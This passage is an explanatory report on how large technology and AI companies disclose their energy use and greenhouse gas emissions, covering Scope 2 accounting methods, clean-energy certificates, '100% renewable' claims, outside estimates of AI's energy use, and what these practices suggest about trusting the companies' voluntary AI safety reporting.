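# What AI companies' energy and emissions disclosures reveal about trusting their voluntary safety reporting

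## What emissions reports and AI safety reports contain

Large technology companies publish two kinds of report on the side effects of their business. Environmental reports, the older kind, cover each year's greenhouse gas emissions, energy use and water use. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each publish one, and the data centers that run AI models are a main reason their emissions are rising. AI safety reports, the newer kind, describe what harm a model might make possible, how its developer tested for that harm, and which precautions the developer took. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose main business is AI models, also publish safety documents but have disclosed very little about their emissions.

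Readers of both kinds of report must largely take the company's word, because the company gathers the data, makes many of the choices of method and writes the text, and few outsiders can inspect a data center or an unreleased model. Emissions are easier to check than safety, because a tonne of gas or a megawatt-hour of electricity means the same thing at every firm and often shows up in grid records or permits. Readers may therefore be tempted to use a firm's environmental report to judge how honestly it reports on itself, and to apply that judgment to its safety claims.

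### How companies count emissions

An emissions inventory is a company's tally of the greenhouse gases it counts as its own in a given year, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that puts methane and other gases on the same scale as carbon dioxide). Most companies follow standards from the GHG Protocol, a private body, that sort emissions into three "scopes". *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, briefly defines them. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as a diesel generator at a data center. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the chain from suppliers to customers, including those from making the chips and using the company's products.

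The same emissions can fall under different scopes for different firms. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) describes the Colossus data centers near Memphis, which run on gas turbines. They belong to xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, and Anthropic pays billions of dollars to use computers there. If SpaceX controls the turbines, their emissions are Scope 1 for SpaceX. Anthropic, as a tenant, might report its share under Scope 3. This overlap is deliberate, because an inventory is meant to show which emissions a company contributes to, but it means that adding up the firms' totals doesn't give a figure for the industry.

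There are two ways to count Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average carbon intensity of the grids where it uses it. The market-based method also accounts for the clean-energy contracts and certificates the company has bought. Suppose a data center uses 100,000 megawatt-hours in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If the owner buys certificates for 90,000 of those megawatt-hours, only the remaining 10,000 count under the market-based method, and the figure drops to about 4,000 tonnes. Both figures are correct, though the data center draws the same electricity from the same grid with or without the certificates.

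An energy certificate is a tradable claim to one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. It is "unbundled" if it is sold separately from the electricity. A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy the output of a particular plant, and it often helps the developer finance a new one. The best argument for market-based counting is that a contract that gets a new wind farm built does reduce emissions, but the buyer's location-based figure barely reflects that reduction. An unbundled certificate from a wind farm that would have run anyway does not reduce emissions, yet it can lower the buyer's market-based figure as much as such a contract does.

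Microsoft's latest accounts show how much such purchases can affect reported emissions. In its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report*, which covers fiscal year 2025, Microsoft says it paused its use of unbundled certificates that add no new generation. Scope 2 emissions rose from nearly 2% of its total to 13%. Data center growth also contributed to the rise, but the pause itself changed nothing at any power station that year. Microsoft also reports that it matched 100% of its annual electricity use with renewable energy, but its own inventory still includes emissions from that electricity.

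Announcements of new contracts need similar care. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) opens with the more than 12 gigawatts of clean energy that the company contracted in 2025. According to a footnote, the total includes power purchase agreements, energy storage and agreements under which Google receives certificates, and actual generation may differ. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), compares the amount, "once operational", with the needs of a country the size of Greece. According to the trade publication ESG Dive, Google also applies certificates to part of the electricity its suppliers use, which lowers its Scope 3 figure. Google no longer applies carbon credits, which are payments for cutting or removing emissions elsewhere.

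None of these inventories reports AI's emissions separately. Eric Masanet, who studies data centers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says in Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that "most or any" of the industry's reports lack a line item for AI. Separating these emissions is difficult partly because accountants have not agreed on how to allocate those from training a large model or making the hardware. Maura Hodge of the accounting firm KPMG told Raimonde and Maxwell that no standardized measurement exists yet. A company could still publish its own estimate and explain the method.

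### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework usually names a few of these capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human guidance or giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The developer tests its models as they grow stronger, and if one reaches a threshold, the developer must add safeguards before release or hold the model back. Amazon describes its framework in a paragraph of its *2025 Sustainability Report*, a few pages from its carbon totals. The company writes that its models are not to exceed specified risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place".

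A system card, which some firms call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. It can run from a few pages to hundreds.

The two safety documents correspond to different environmental documents, and comparisons that overlook this are misleading. A framework describes what a company plans to do, so it is comparable to a climate pledge, such as Amazon's goal of net-zero carbon by 2040. A system card describes work already done, so it is comparable to an emissions inventory. Keeping a pledge is also separate from reporting well, since a firm can break its pledge while publishing accurate numbers or keep it while reporting badly.

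System cards also lack most of what makes emissions inventories comparable between firms. AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne used for emissions. Developers choose many of their own tests, decide how hard to push the model during them and judge what score should cause concern. Management standards exist, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* includes the company's certification under one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI governance. But such standards cover how a company organizes its work and do not produce results that a reader could compare between firms.

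### What "voluntary" means

Emissions reporting is now only partly voluntary. Marketplace credits European Union disclosure rules for the totals that Google and Microsoft publish, but this can be only part of the explanation, because Google has issued eleven annual reports and began well before the current EU directive. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission has moved to scrap its climate disclosure rules, which leaves California as the main source of legal pressure. The state's law SB 253 applies to US companies that do business there and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their emissions by the GHG Protocol's standard, according to Linklaters' *California SB 253 CARB defers first year reporting deadline to November 10*. The first reports, on Scopes 1 and 2, were due on November 10, 2026.

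One day earlier, a federal appeals court had declined to block those reports but held that the law's Scope 3 requirement, which was to start in 2027, likely violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster expects that requirement to remain on hold for the foreseeable future. For a large American firm with no European obligation, reporting Scopes 1 and 2 is now compulsory, but reporting Scope 3, the largest share of Microsoft's total emissions, is still voluntary.

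AI companies' safety reporting began as a voluntary commitment. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and to release a report on their tests with each new frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. New York and Illinois have followed with similar measures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

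The two California laws give companies discretion over different things. Under SB 253, companies must use an outside method to report emissions, so their discretion lies mainly in what they assign to Scope 3. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them decide most of what it demands. A safety commitment that a company now calls voluntary may therefore be a promise with no law behind it, or a standard the company chose for itself in a document it must publish by law.

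### Who publishes what

The table covers full inventories, meaning all three scopes, and safety frameworks.

| Firm | Full emissions inventory | Safety framework, with year of first version |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, yearly | Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 |
| Microsoft | Yes, yearly | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 |
| Amazon | Yes, yearly | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 2025 |
| Meta | Yes, yearly | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 |
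| OpenAI | None before the November 2026 deadline | Preparedness Framework, 2023 |
| Anthropic | None before the November 2026 deadline | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | None as of August 2026 | Risk Management Framework, 2025 |

The four older firms also pay for some outside checking. Deloitte & Touche reviewed specified parts of Microsoft's environmental data, and Amazon publishes assurance statements with its tables. Meta is the most recent of the four to report this year. Its sustainability page, *Connecting to a better reality*, dates the new report to November 19, 2026, and lists separate goals for Scopes 1 and 2 and for Scope 3.

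In August 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its emissions, set a net-zero goal or published a sustainability report, and that SpaceX had left emissions out of the prospectus for its stock market listing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for California's deadline. Anthropic had hired Watershed, a carbon accounting company, and OpenAI was coordinating with its data center partners. But even if both companies file on time in November, their filings could reveal little. Both rent most of their computing, and Raimonde and Maxwell point out that they could classify the emissions from it as Scope 3, which would delay disclosure. In August the delay looked like one year, but since the court's ruling it could be indefinite.

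Outsiders still rely on estimates of AI companies' emissions. On December 3, 2026, the research group Leitmotiv and environmental lawyers at ClientEarth filed a complaint about OpenAI with the UN Human Rights Council. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) uses the group's own estimate of the company's emissions. In the complaint, the two groups ask the Council's experts to clarify, among other things, what information OpenAI must share.

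### Three disclosure gaps

A disclosure gap is the difference between what a firm reports and what a fuller or independent account shows. There are at least three kinds, and readers can draw different conclusions about the firm from each, though critics of technology companies often treat them all as a form of lying.

The most obvious fault in a report is a false figure, meaning a number that is wrong by the firm's own stated method. For example, a company might buy 1.3 million megawatt-hours and report one million, or a developer's system card might give a test score that its model never got. Readers can't tell from the report alone whether a false figure is an honest mistake or an invention, so it matters how the error arose and whether the firm corrected it.

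A true figure calculated by a favorable method is far more common. A low market-based total is the standard example. Another is Google's web page for its 2026 report, where the six highlights include 58 million tonnes of "avoided" emissions, calculated against a scenario in which Google took no action, but omit its actual total. The equivalent in a system card would be a reassuring test result obtained with little effort to draw out what the model could do. How serious this is depends a good deal on whether the firm also publishes the less flattering number and how easily readers can find it.

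Finally, some figures are missing altogether. OpenAI's and Anthropic's emissions inventories were missing until at least November 2026, and nearly every firm omits the AI share of its emissions. Releasing a model without a system card leaves the same kind of gap. Omissions can be hard to separate from favorable methods. If a developer truthfully reports small Scope 1 and 2 emissions but leaves its rented data centers to an unpublished Scope 3, its filing is accurate but omits most of its footprint.

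A proven false figure in an emissions report would be the strongest reason to trust the same firm's safety reports less. Different staff write the two kinds of report, but the same executives and lawyers are usually responsible for both, and a company that lets an invented number through in one may well do so in the other. A favorable accounting method is weaker evidence of dishonesty, since the rules permit it and competitors use it too. It may still reveal a habit of choosing the more flattering of two permitted numbers, and safety testing offers many more such choices than carbon accounting does. A missing emissions inventory is the hardest to interpret. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company has to discuss a climate risk when neither regulators nor shareholders demand it. On that view, a missing inventory reflects the absence of pressure more than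 the firm's character. This fits the record of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were the first of the seven to publish safety frameworks.

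## Location-based and market-based emissions totals

The choice between the two Scope 2 methods changes the result of an emissions inventory more than any other choice. For the same electricity, Meta's 2024 location-based total was more than 4,000 times its market-based total. Journalists and campaigners have treated differences like this as evidence that technology companies conceal most of their emissions. The companies answer that they follow the accepted standard.

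### Three totals for one data center

A data center that uses 1,000,000 megawatt-hours in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour would have a location-based total of 400,000 tonnes. If its owner held certificates for 950,000 megawatt-hours of wind and solar power from the same year, its market-based total would be 20,000 tonnes, because only the 50,000 megawatt-hours without certificates would count toward it.

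This calculation compares yearly totals, so wind and solar power generated at other times can count toward the electricity the data center uses on calm nights. Hourly matching is stricter because it counts clean electricity only if a plant generated it in the same hour that the data center used it. Suppose 600,000 of the 950,000 megawatt-hours meet that condition. The data center then has 400,000 uncovered megawatt-hours and a total of 160,000 tonnes, eight times the market-based figure. The GHG Protocol has proposed making hourly matching part of its standard, but for now companies may match by the year.

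Even the hourly figure is an approximation, because it assumes that the grid was as clean as usual during the uncovered hours. If the grid burned more gas at night and emitted 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the total would be 200,000 tonnes. Hourly matching also gives the owner no credit for the other 350,000 megawatt-hours, which went to other customers. Some of that power may have reduced emissions by letting a gas plant run less, but some may have arrived at noon on a grid that already had more solar power than it could use, where it reduced emissions very little.

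All three totals also do not account for whether the wind and solar farms would have existed without the owner's money. None of them measures how much the company has changed global emissions, though companies and critics often argue as if one did.

### The four companies' totals

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all publish both totals, and accountants have reviewed them, though less thoroughly than in a full examination. The totals for Google, Amazon and Meta come from three Ernst & Young reports, each titled *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. The report for Google is addressed to its parent company, Alphabet. Amazon's covers 2025 and Meta's covers 2024. Microsoft's totals come from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), which covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025.

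| Firm and year | Location-based Scope 2 (tonnes) | Market-based Scope 2 (tonnes) | Ratio | Reduction from contracts and certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 15,148,700 | 2,815,000 | 5.4 | 81% |
| Microsoft, FY2025 | 12,030,556 | 2,707,428 | 4.4 | 77% |
| Amazon, 2025 | 21.82 million | 3.74 million | 5.8 | 83% |
| Meta, 2024 | 5,967,348 | 1,358 | 4,394 | 99.98% |

Meta has the largest ratio of the four because it bought clean energy claims for nearly all of its electricity, while the others left part of theirs uncovered. But a ratio grows without limit as the smaller number approaches zero. In tonnes, Meta's difference is the smallest in the table, at about 6 million, and Amazon's is the largest, at 18 million.

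Meta and Microsoft draw on grids with nearly the same carbon intensity. Dividing each company's location-based total by its electricity use gives about 0.32 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Their market-based totals differ by a factor of 2,000 because of what each company bought and chose to count.

The two totals can also move in opposite directions. Meta's *FY2023 Independent Accountants Review Report* (2024) gives a location-based total of 5,141,350 tonnes and a market-based total of 1,658 tonnes. A year later, the location-based total was 16% higher and the market-based total was 18% lower. A reader who saw only the market-based figures would conclude that Meta's electricity had become slightly cleaner, and would not see that the company was using much more of it.

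Meta's latest figures, for 2025, continue the upward trend. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that emissions from Meta's electricity grew by almost 38%, which would put its location-based Scope 2 total at about 8.2 million tonnes. Across all three scopes, Meta emitted 11.9 million tonnes by the market-based method and 21.7 million by the location-based method.

The gap of several thousand to one in Scope 2 shrinks to less than two to one when Scope 3 is included, because making chips and building data centers produces so much of the total. Google's total across all scopes is about 18.8 million tonnes with market-based Scope 2 and 31.2 million with location-based. The market-based method therefore lowers Google's total by more than 12 million tonnes, but this is a smaller share of the company's footprint than the Scope 2 figures alone might suggest.

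The companies also don't all calculate their market-based totals the same way. A common problem is double counting. When Google buys the certificates from a wind farm, only Google should claim that clean power. But the average for the local grid still includes the wind farm, so a neighboring company that buys no certificates and uses the grid average gets some of the credit too. Using a "residual mix" fixes this, because that average leaves out the power other buyers have already claimed.

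Complete residual figures exist only for Europe. Google acknowledges in its schedule that double counting may occur elsewhere. Microsoft uses residual figures in Europe and ordinary grid averages in other markets. Amazon and Meta also use a partial residual mix for the United States that excludes only sales certified by one program, Green-e. These differences have little effect on a company with certificates for nearly all its electricity, but they make close comparisons between the other three unreliable.

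### Microsoft stops counting short-term certificates

Between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 total rose more than tenfold, from 259,090 to 2,707,428 tonnes. Over the same period, its electricity use grew by only 24% and its location-based total by 21%.

Nearly all of the rest comes from a change in what Microsoft buys and counts. In February 2025 the company stopped buying what it calls "spot" certificates, and it left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year. It defines these as unbundled certificates that do not come through a utility's contract and that the seller delivers in full within two years of the deal. Microsoft says these purchases, along with carbon removal credits from existing projects, had supported its past claims to be carbon neutral, and that it had "reevaluated" how well they served its long-term goal. It now puts the money into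 long-term contracts. The company concedes that it may not be carbon neutral for a time because of the change.

Microsoft's definition still includes "other long-term contracts for environmental attributes", so an unbundled certificate could qualify if the agreement ran for longer than two years. A longer contract gives a developer more security, but it may not have led to a new plant.

The effects varied greatly by region.

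| Region | Market-based, FY2024 (tonnes) | Market-based, FY2025 (tonnes) | Location-based, FY2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1,325 | 1,232 | 6,273,714 |
| Asia | 232,566 | 2,048,573 | 3,140,476 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 25,052 | 623,832 | 2,535,347 |
| Latin America | 147 | 33,791 | 81,019 |
| Total | 259,090 | 2,707,428 | 12,030,556 |

About three-quarters of the increase came from Asia. In North America the market-based total fell slightly, even though the region accounts for more than half of Microsoft's location-based emissions. The company evidently has enough long-term contracts there to bring its market-based emissions almost to zero without spot certificates. Giving up those certificates therefore narrowed the gap between the two methods in Asia and Europe, but North American location-based emissions were still about 5,000 times the market-based total.

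The change also distorts Microsoft's overall trend, because the company did not remove spot certificates from its figures for earlier years. Its total for all three scopes rose 27%, from 16.7 million to 21.1 million tonnes, and market-based Scope 2 emissions account for more than half of that increase. With location-based Scope 2 figures in both years, the total would have been higher, at about 30 million tonnes, but the increase would have been smaller, at 15%.

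S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) likewise attributes the Scope 2 increase largely to the shift in accounting and purchasing. Its analysts argue that the new policy could cut real emissions more than the old one did if Microsoft follows through on its investments. Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, lists increases of 45% for Meta, 25% for Microsoft, 18% for Google and 16% for Amazon. Much of Microsoft's increase comes from the new policy, which most critics of certificates would welcome, so any comparison with its competitors' growth should account for the change.

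Microsoft's decision is some evidence of good faith, because the GHG Protocol did not require it and the company must have known it would bring unflattering headlines. But the old totals now look less trustworthy, since Microsoft itself doubts the purchases that had kept them low.

### What "100% renewable" means

Microsoft, Google and Meta each report matching 100% of their electricity with renewable energy (clean and renewable energy, in Meta's current wording), but they define this in at least two ways.

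Microsoft's fact sheet lists 34,534,392 megawatt-hours of "matched" renewable electricity for fiscal year 2025, which is 93% of the 37,026,353 megawatt-hours used. The sheet also gives a figure of 100% for "direct" renewable electricity. The direct measure adds the renewable power already in the local grid, which Microsoft describes as "outside of the control or influence" of the company. That power accounts for the additional 7 percentage points or so.

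There is some reason to count the renewable power already on a region's grid. If a tenth of that grid's power comes from dams and wind farms, a company there arguably needs contracts for only the other nine-tenths of its use. Microsoft also limits the practice to regions where it judges that no other customer has a separate claim to that power. But most readers of "100% renewable" would probably assume that the company bought or generated all the renewable power it counts.

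The two measures also show how much Microsoft once relied on spot certificates. In fiscal year 2023, its matched electricity equaled 100% of its use, while the direct measure, which excludes spot certificates, was 59%. Spot certificates must therefore have covered at least 41% of the company's electricity that year, or about 9.7 million megawatt-hours. In fiscal year 2024, they covered at least 22%.

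When Microsoft gave up the certificates, it also stopped reporting the older percentage, which would have dropped from 100% to 93%. It kept reporting the direct percentage, which rose from 78% to 100%. Microsoft had set its 2025 target using the direct measure, so it did not create a new measure to preserve the claim. Readers can still calculate the 93% from the published megawatt-hours, but few will do so.

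Microsoft reports both 100% renewable electricity and 2.7 million tonnes of market-based emissions from electricity. Neither percentage explains this, but geography is probably part of the reason. Microsoft divides its worldwide renewable electricity by its worldwide electricity use, so a surplus of contracts in one region can make up for a shortage in another. The GHG Protocol's stricter market-based method requires certificates from the market where the company used the electricity.

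Microsoft's numbers fit this explanation. Dividing its market-based emissions by its unmatched electricity gives almost 1.1 tonnes per megawatt-hour, more than a typical coal plant emits. So more electricity must have lacked local coverage than the worldwide total implies. Even in fiscal year 2024, when its matched electricity equaled its use, Microsoft had 232,566 tonnes of market-based emissions in Asia.

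Google calculates its 100% renewable electricity figure in much the same way. According to Ernst & Young, Alphabet adds together its contracts, its on-site generation and the renewable electricity in the grids where it operates, then divides by its worldwide electricity use. In the Asia-Pacific region, Google's location-based total was 2,246,900 tonnes and its market-based total was 1,882,600, so contracts lowered the total by only about a sixth. In North America they lowered it by 93%. A customer who runs software in a Google data center in Asia could easily mistake the worldwide figure for a description of that data center's electricity.

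Meta's definition is the narrowest of the three. It counts on-site generation and contracts but excludes the grid's own share, according to Ernst & Young's schedule for 2024. This is consistent with a market-based total close to zero. The definition still allows annual matching, so a solar farm's surplus in June can cover a data center's use on a December night. A buyer comparing the companies' claims would need to read the notes to learn that they define "100%" differently, though none of the three definitions is false on its own terms.

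### The Guardian's analysis and the Kairos dispute

The best-known criticism of market-based totals came in 2024, when the Guardian compared the two methods for data centers owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. It concluded that their emissions from 2020 to 2022 were probably 662% higher than officially reported. Computing, a British trade publication, gives two examples in its article on the analysis, *Big Tech's datacentre emissions much higher than officially reported*. Meta's official figure for 2022 was 273 tonnes, while its location-based total was more than 3.8 million. Microsoft's official figure was 280,782 tonnes, compared with a location-based total of 6.1 million.

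The newspaper treated the market-based figure as the official one and the location-based figure as the real one, and measured the difference. It left out Amazon, the largest emitter of the group, because Amazon's data centers were hard to separate from its warehouses and delivery business. The analysis covered data centers the companies owned, at a time when they were increasingly renting space from others.

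The Guardian's arithmetic is correct, but "officially reported" is misleading because the companies' official reporting also included location-based totals. For fiscal year 2022, Microsoft's current fact sheet lists a location-based total of 6,381,250 tonnes and a market-based total of 288,029. Both are close to the Guardian's numbers, even though the fact sheet covers the whole company and includes later revisions. The newspaper did something useful by drawing attention to a published number that few people had read.

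The 662% figure is also out of date. Microsoft's ratio was about 22 in fiscal year 2022 and reached 38 in 2024, before the change in policy brought it down to 4.4. In the latest totals in the table, the combined location-based emissions of Google, Microsoft and Meta are six times their market-based emissions. These totals cover whole companies and leave out Apple, so the comparison isn't an update of the Guardian's result, but it suggests that the gap remains large.

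Jay Dietrich of the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, told the Guardian that location-based accounting is "the right metric" because it reflects the energy a data center actually consumes.

In 2025 Google reported that emissions from its data centers had fallen 12% between 2023 and 2024. The Kairos Fellowship, an activist group, used Google's data to calculate that the company's location-based Scope 2 emissions had risen 22% over the same period. Google told Monica Eng of Axios that the analysis "distorts the facts". A spokesperson pointed out that the company follows the GHG Protocol, that a third party checks its figures and that an outside body has validated its reduction target. Franz Michael, who co-wrote the Kairos report, told Eng that Google's own checked data showed it had failed to reduce its emissions "by any amount".

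Both percentages can be right, because Google's accounts for the company's energy purchases and Kairos's does not. Google's figure also covers only data centers, while Kairos's covers all of Scope 2, so the accounting method does not explain the whole gap.

Google's reply didn't address Kairos's main complaint, which was that a reader who sees "data center emissions fell" will think the data centers caused less pollution, when the power plants supplying them had probably emitted more. Kairos had not accused Google of breaking the GHG Protocol's rules or miscalculating its emissions. But Michael also went too far. The location-based total barely reflects the effect of contracts, so a rise in it does not prove that Google's purchases achieved nothing.

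Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Eng that Google's practice is widely accepted but does not capture the company's full responsibility, because data centers run on whatever mix of power the grid supplies at the time. Jackson Morris of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said Google is more transparent than other large technology companies.

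A year later, Google again chose the market-based figure for its announcement. Brandt listed a 2% cut in "operational emissions" among the highlights of 2025. These emissions, the sum of Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2, were about 2.9 million tonnes. With location-based Scope 2, they would have been 15.2 million tonnes. Google's footprint across all three scopes grew by 18% in the same year.

### The case for market-based totals

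A company judged only on its location-based total would have little reason to sign a contract for clean power, because it could lower that total only by using less electricity or moving to a cleaner grid. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants companies to finance new clean power plants.

Some contracts do bring new supply rather than relabel power that would have existed anyway. S&P Global put Microsoft's contracted clean energy at about 40 gigawatts in 26 countries. One of these contracts is a 20-year agreement for 835 megawatts from a shut-down reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner is now restarting.

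A weaker example from the same portfolio is Microsoft's long-term contract for the output of Hawks Nest, a nearly century-old hydroelectric plant in West Virginia. The owner is modernizing the plant to produce more, so the deal may add some clean electricity, but the plant was probably already producing most of what Microsoft will claim.

Much of the contracted power is not being generated yet. About half of Microsoft's contracted capacity is still in planning. Meta has contracted for more than 30 gigawatts, and Harder notes that less than half of it is generating. Plants that are not running produce no certificates, so they don't lower either company's current market-based total. The contracts do show that the companies are spending money on future supply, which the location-based total would not reflect.

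Data centers need power now, and in Louisiana the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units, with a combined capacity of more than 5,200 megawatts, to serve Meta. If a utility burns the gas, the emissions count as Meta's Scope 2. The units would raise Meta's location-based total, but they would add almost nothing to its market-based total as long as Meta keeps its goal of matching all of its annual electricity use with clean energy and buys enough certificates in the right market. Readers need the location-based figure to see how AI is affecting power plants, and details of the company's contracts, including the age of each plant, to see what it is doing in response.

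The companies' strongest defense is that all four publish both totals, as the GHG Protocol requires of any company that operates where certificates are sold. The Guardian's and Kairos's criticism rests entirely on numbers that the companies either released or made it possible to calculate.

### A favorable method, with the alternative on record

The two totals therefore differ because the market-based method is more favorable to the companies. Nothing in the four companies' accounts suggests that a market-based total is wrong under the rules they cite, and the companies report both totals, at least for their operations as a whole.

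The size of the gap between the two totals is poor evidence about a company's honesty. Meta has the most extreme ratio but also the strictest definition of 100% renewable of the three compared here. The placement of the two totals is more informative, because each company chooses it. Microsoft prints them on adjacent rows of the first table in its fact sheet, although its grand total uses only the market-based one. Google lists both in its reviewed schedule but used only the lower one for its 2% announcement. Amazon gives the market-based total its own row in its reviewed schedule but puts the location-based total in the third footnote, although that total, 21.82 million tonnes, is the largest number in the document.

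## Outside estimates of AI energy use and emissions

The large technology companies don't report AI separately from their other computing, so outsiders estimate its energy use and emissions by counting chips, studying data centers through satellite images and permits, looking up the carbon intensity of local grids, or following the companies' spending. Every method uses an assumption to fill a gap in the companies' reports, and those assumptions cause most of the disagreement between estimates.

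A few AI companies have published figures for the energy use or emissions of a single prompt. These figures are tiny, and readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from them about total energy use or emissions.

### Chip shipments and power ratings

Analysts usually estimate the whole industry's energy use from chip shipments. They work out how many AI chips are running, multiply by the average power each one draws, and add the power used for cooling and other equipment.

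Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, has done this in the most detail. Its December 2024 report, summarized in Berkeley Lab (2025), estimated that data centers' electricity demand had tripled in a decade and would double or triple again by 2028. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) updated that work in June 2026 in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. Their shipment data, mainly from the market research firm IDC, show that just over seven million AI accelerators (the specialized chips that train and run models) shipped in 2024. They sort the chips into servers of different sizes and estimate the number in operation by assuming that a server with accelerators lasts five years. Most of the maximum power ratings come from manufacturers' specifications.

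Servers rarely draw their maximum, so the calculation also needs an average:

average power = (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Suppose a server draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. It would average 3.2 kilowatts if it answers users' requests and is busy 20% of the time, or 6.8 kilowatts if it trains models and is busy 80% of the time. The last step is to multiply this average by the ratio of a facility's total electricity use to its computers' use, which is about 1.14 for AI facilities.

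This method gives an estimate of 192 terawatt-hours (192 million megawatt-hours) for all US data centers in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity use. Smith and colleagues project 649 terawatt-hours for 2030, with a range of 521 to 843, and expect AI servers to account for 55% of that.

Utilization and idle power are the weakest inputs, because almost nobody outside the companies can measure them. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed that figure, but other industry experts suggested it could be 50% where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. If the server in the example is rated at 10 kilowatts, assuming 50% instead of 20% would by itself raise its average draw from 3.2 to 5.6 kilowatts.

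The shipment counts are uncertain too. Analysts often estimate chip revenue and divide it by an assumed average price. Recent editions of IDC's data cut the forecast for chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half while raising the revenue forecast, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. For custom chips such as Google's, IDC has only a worldwide number, and Smith and colleagues assign all of it to the United States.

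In early 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) used a broadly similar method and projected about 430 terawatt-hours for 2030, which is below the bottom of the Berkeley range. The range therefore understates how far analysts can disagree, even when their methods are similar.

### Satellite images, permits and grid connections

A single data center is easier to study from its physical equipment. Satellite images can show whether a building is finished and how many cooling units and generators stand beside it. Air permits list the turbines and generators that the operator may run, and utility filings give the size of the grid connection. To estimate annual energy use, an analyst adds up this capacity in megawatts, assumes what share of it the site uses, and multiplies by the hours in a year.

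The main error is treating capacity as use. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50% of their grid connections on average, because they need spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance, though they note that good data on this are lacking. A site with a 1,000-megawatt connection would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year at full capacity but 4.4 at 50%. The seven gas units that Entergy plans for Meta in Louisiana could generate about 46 terawatt-hours a year at full output, two and a half times what Meta used worldwide in 2024. Reporting that figure as the data center's consumption would almost certainly be wrong.

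This method works best for data centers with on-site turbines, such as xAI's Colossus. It is poor at assigning emissions to a company, because a photograph of a building does not show whose models are running inside.

### Local grid data

To turn electricity into emissions, an analyst needs to know where the electricity was used. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (Alex de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimated AI's emissions worldwide. De Vries-Gao's earlier work, based on the chip supply chain, had put AI's power demand at 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and possibly 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The footprint paper had no list of where the AI chips were, so it used an average for all data centers of about 396 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, based on the IEA's estimate of 182 million tonnes from 460 terawatt-hours.

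De Vries-Gao's range for 2025 is 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes, which is what running 9.4 and 23 gigawatts for a year at that intensity would produce. The low figure is for a fleet that didn't grow all year, and the high figure is for one that was already at its December size in January, so the range is not a margin of error, although it is often quoted as one. If capacity grew steadily, the same inputs would give about 56 million tonnes. The range doesn't include the uncertainty in the inputs themselves.

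Emissions estimates depend heavily on where data centers are located. The carbon intensity of the grids that supply Apple's, Google's and Meta's US data centers ranges from 0.17 to 0.46 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the same chips could cause nearly three times the emissions in one place as in another. Emissions estimates can also differ when electricity estimates are similar. De Vries-Gao discusses a preprint by Guidi and colleagues that put US data centers' electricity use at 193 terawatt-hours for the year to August 2024, almost exactly the Berkeley figure for 2024. The preprint also estimated 106 million tonnes of emissions, while the US average carbon intensity would give about 62 million. De Vries-Gao declined to rely on the result because the preprint did not explain why data centers' electricity had become dirtier since 2018 while grids were getting cleaner.

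### Company spending

The newest method estimates emissions from financial reports. *Hyperscaler emissions expected to jump 60 percent in 2026* (Giles, 2026) describes a forecast by Bricola Group, a startup founded by former Amazon economist Jimmy Gillan. The forecast covers five "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centers: Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Gillan compared their past capital spending with their past emissions, then used the relationship to forecast emissions from what they have spent or plan to spend.

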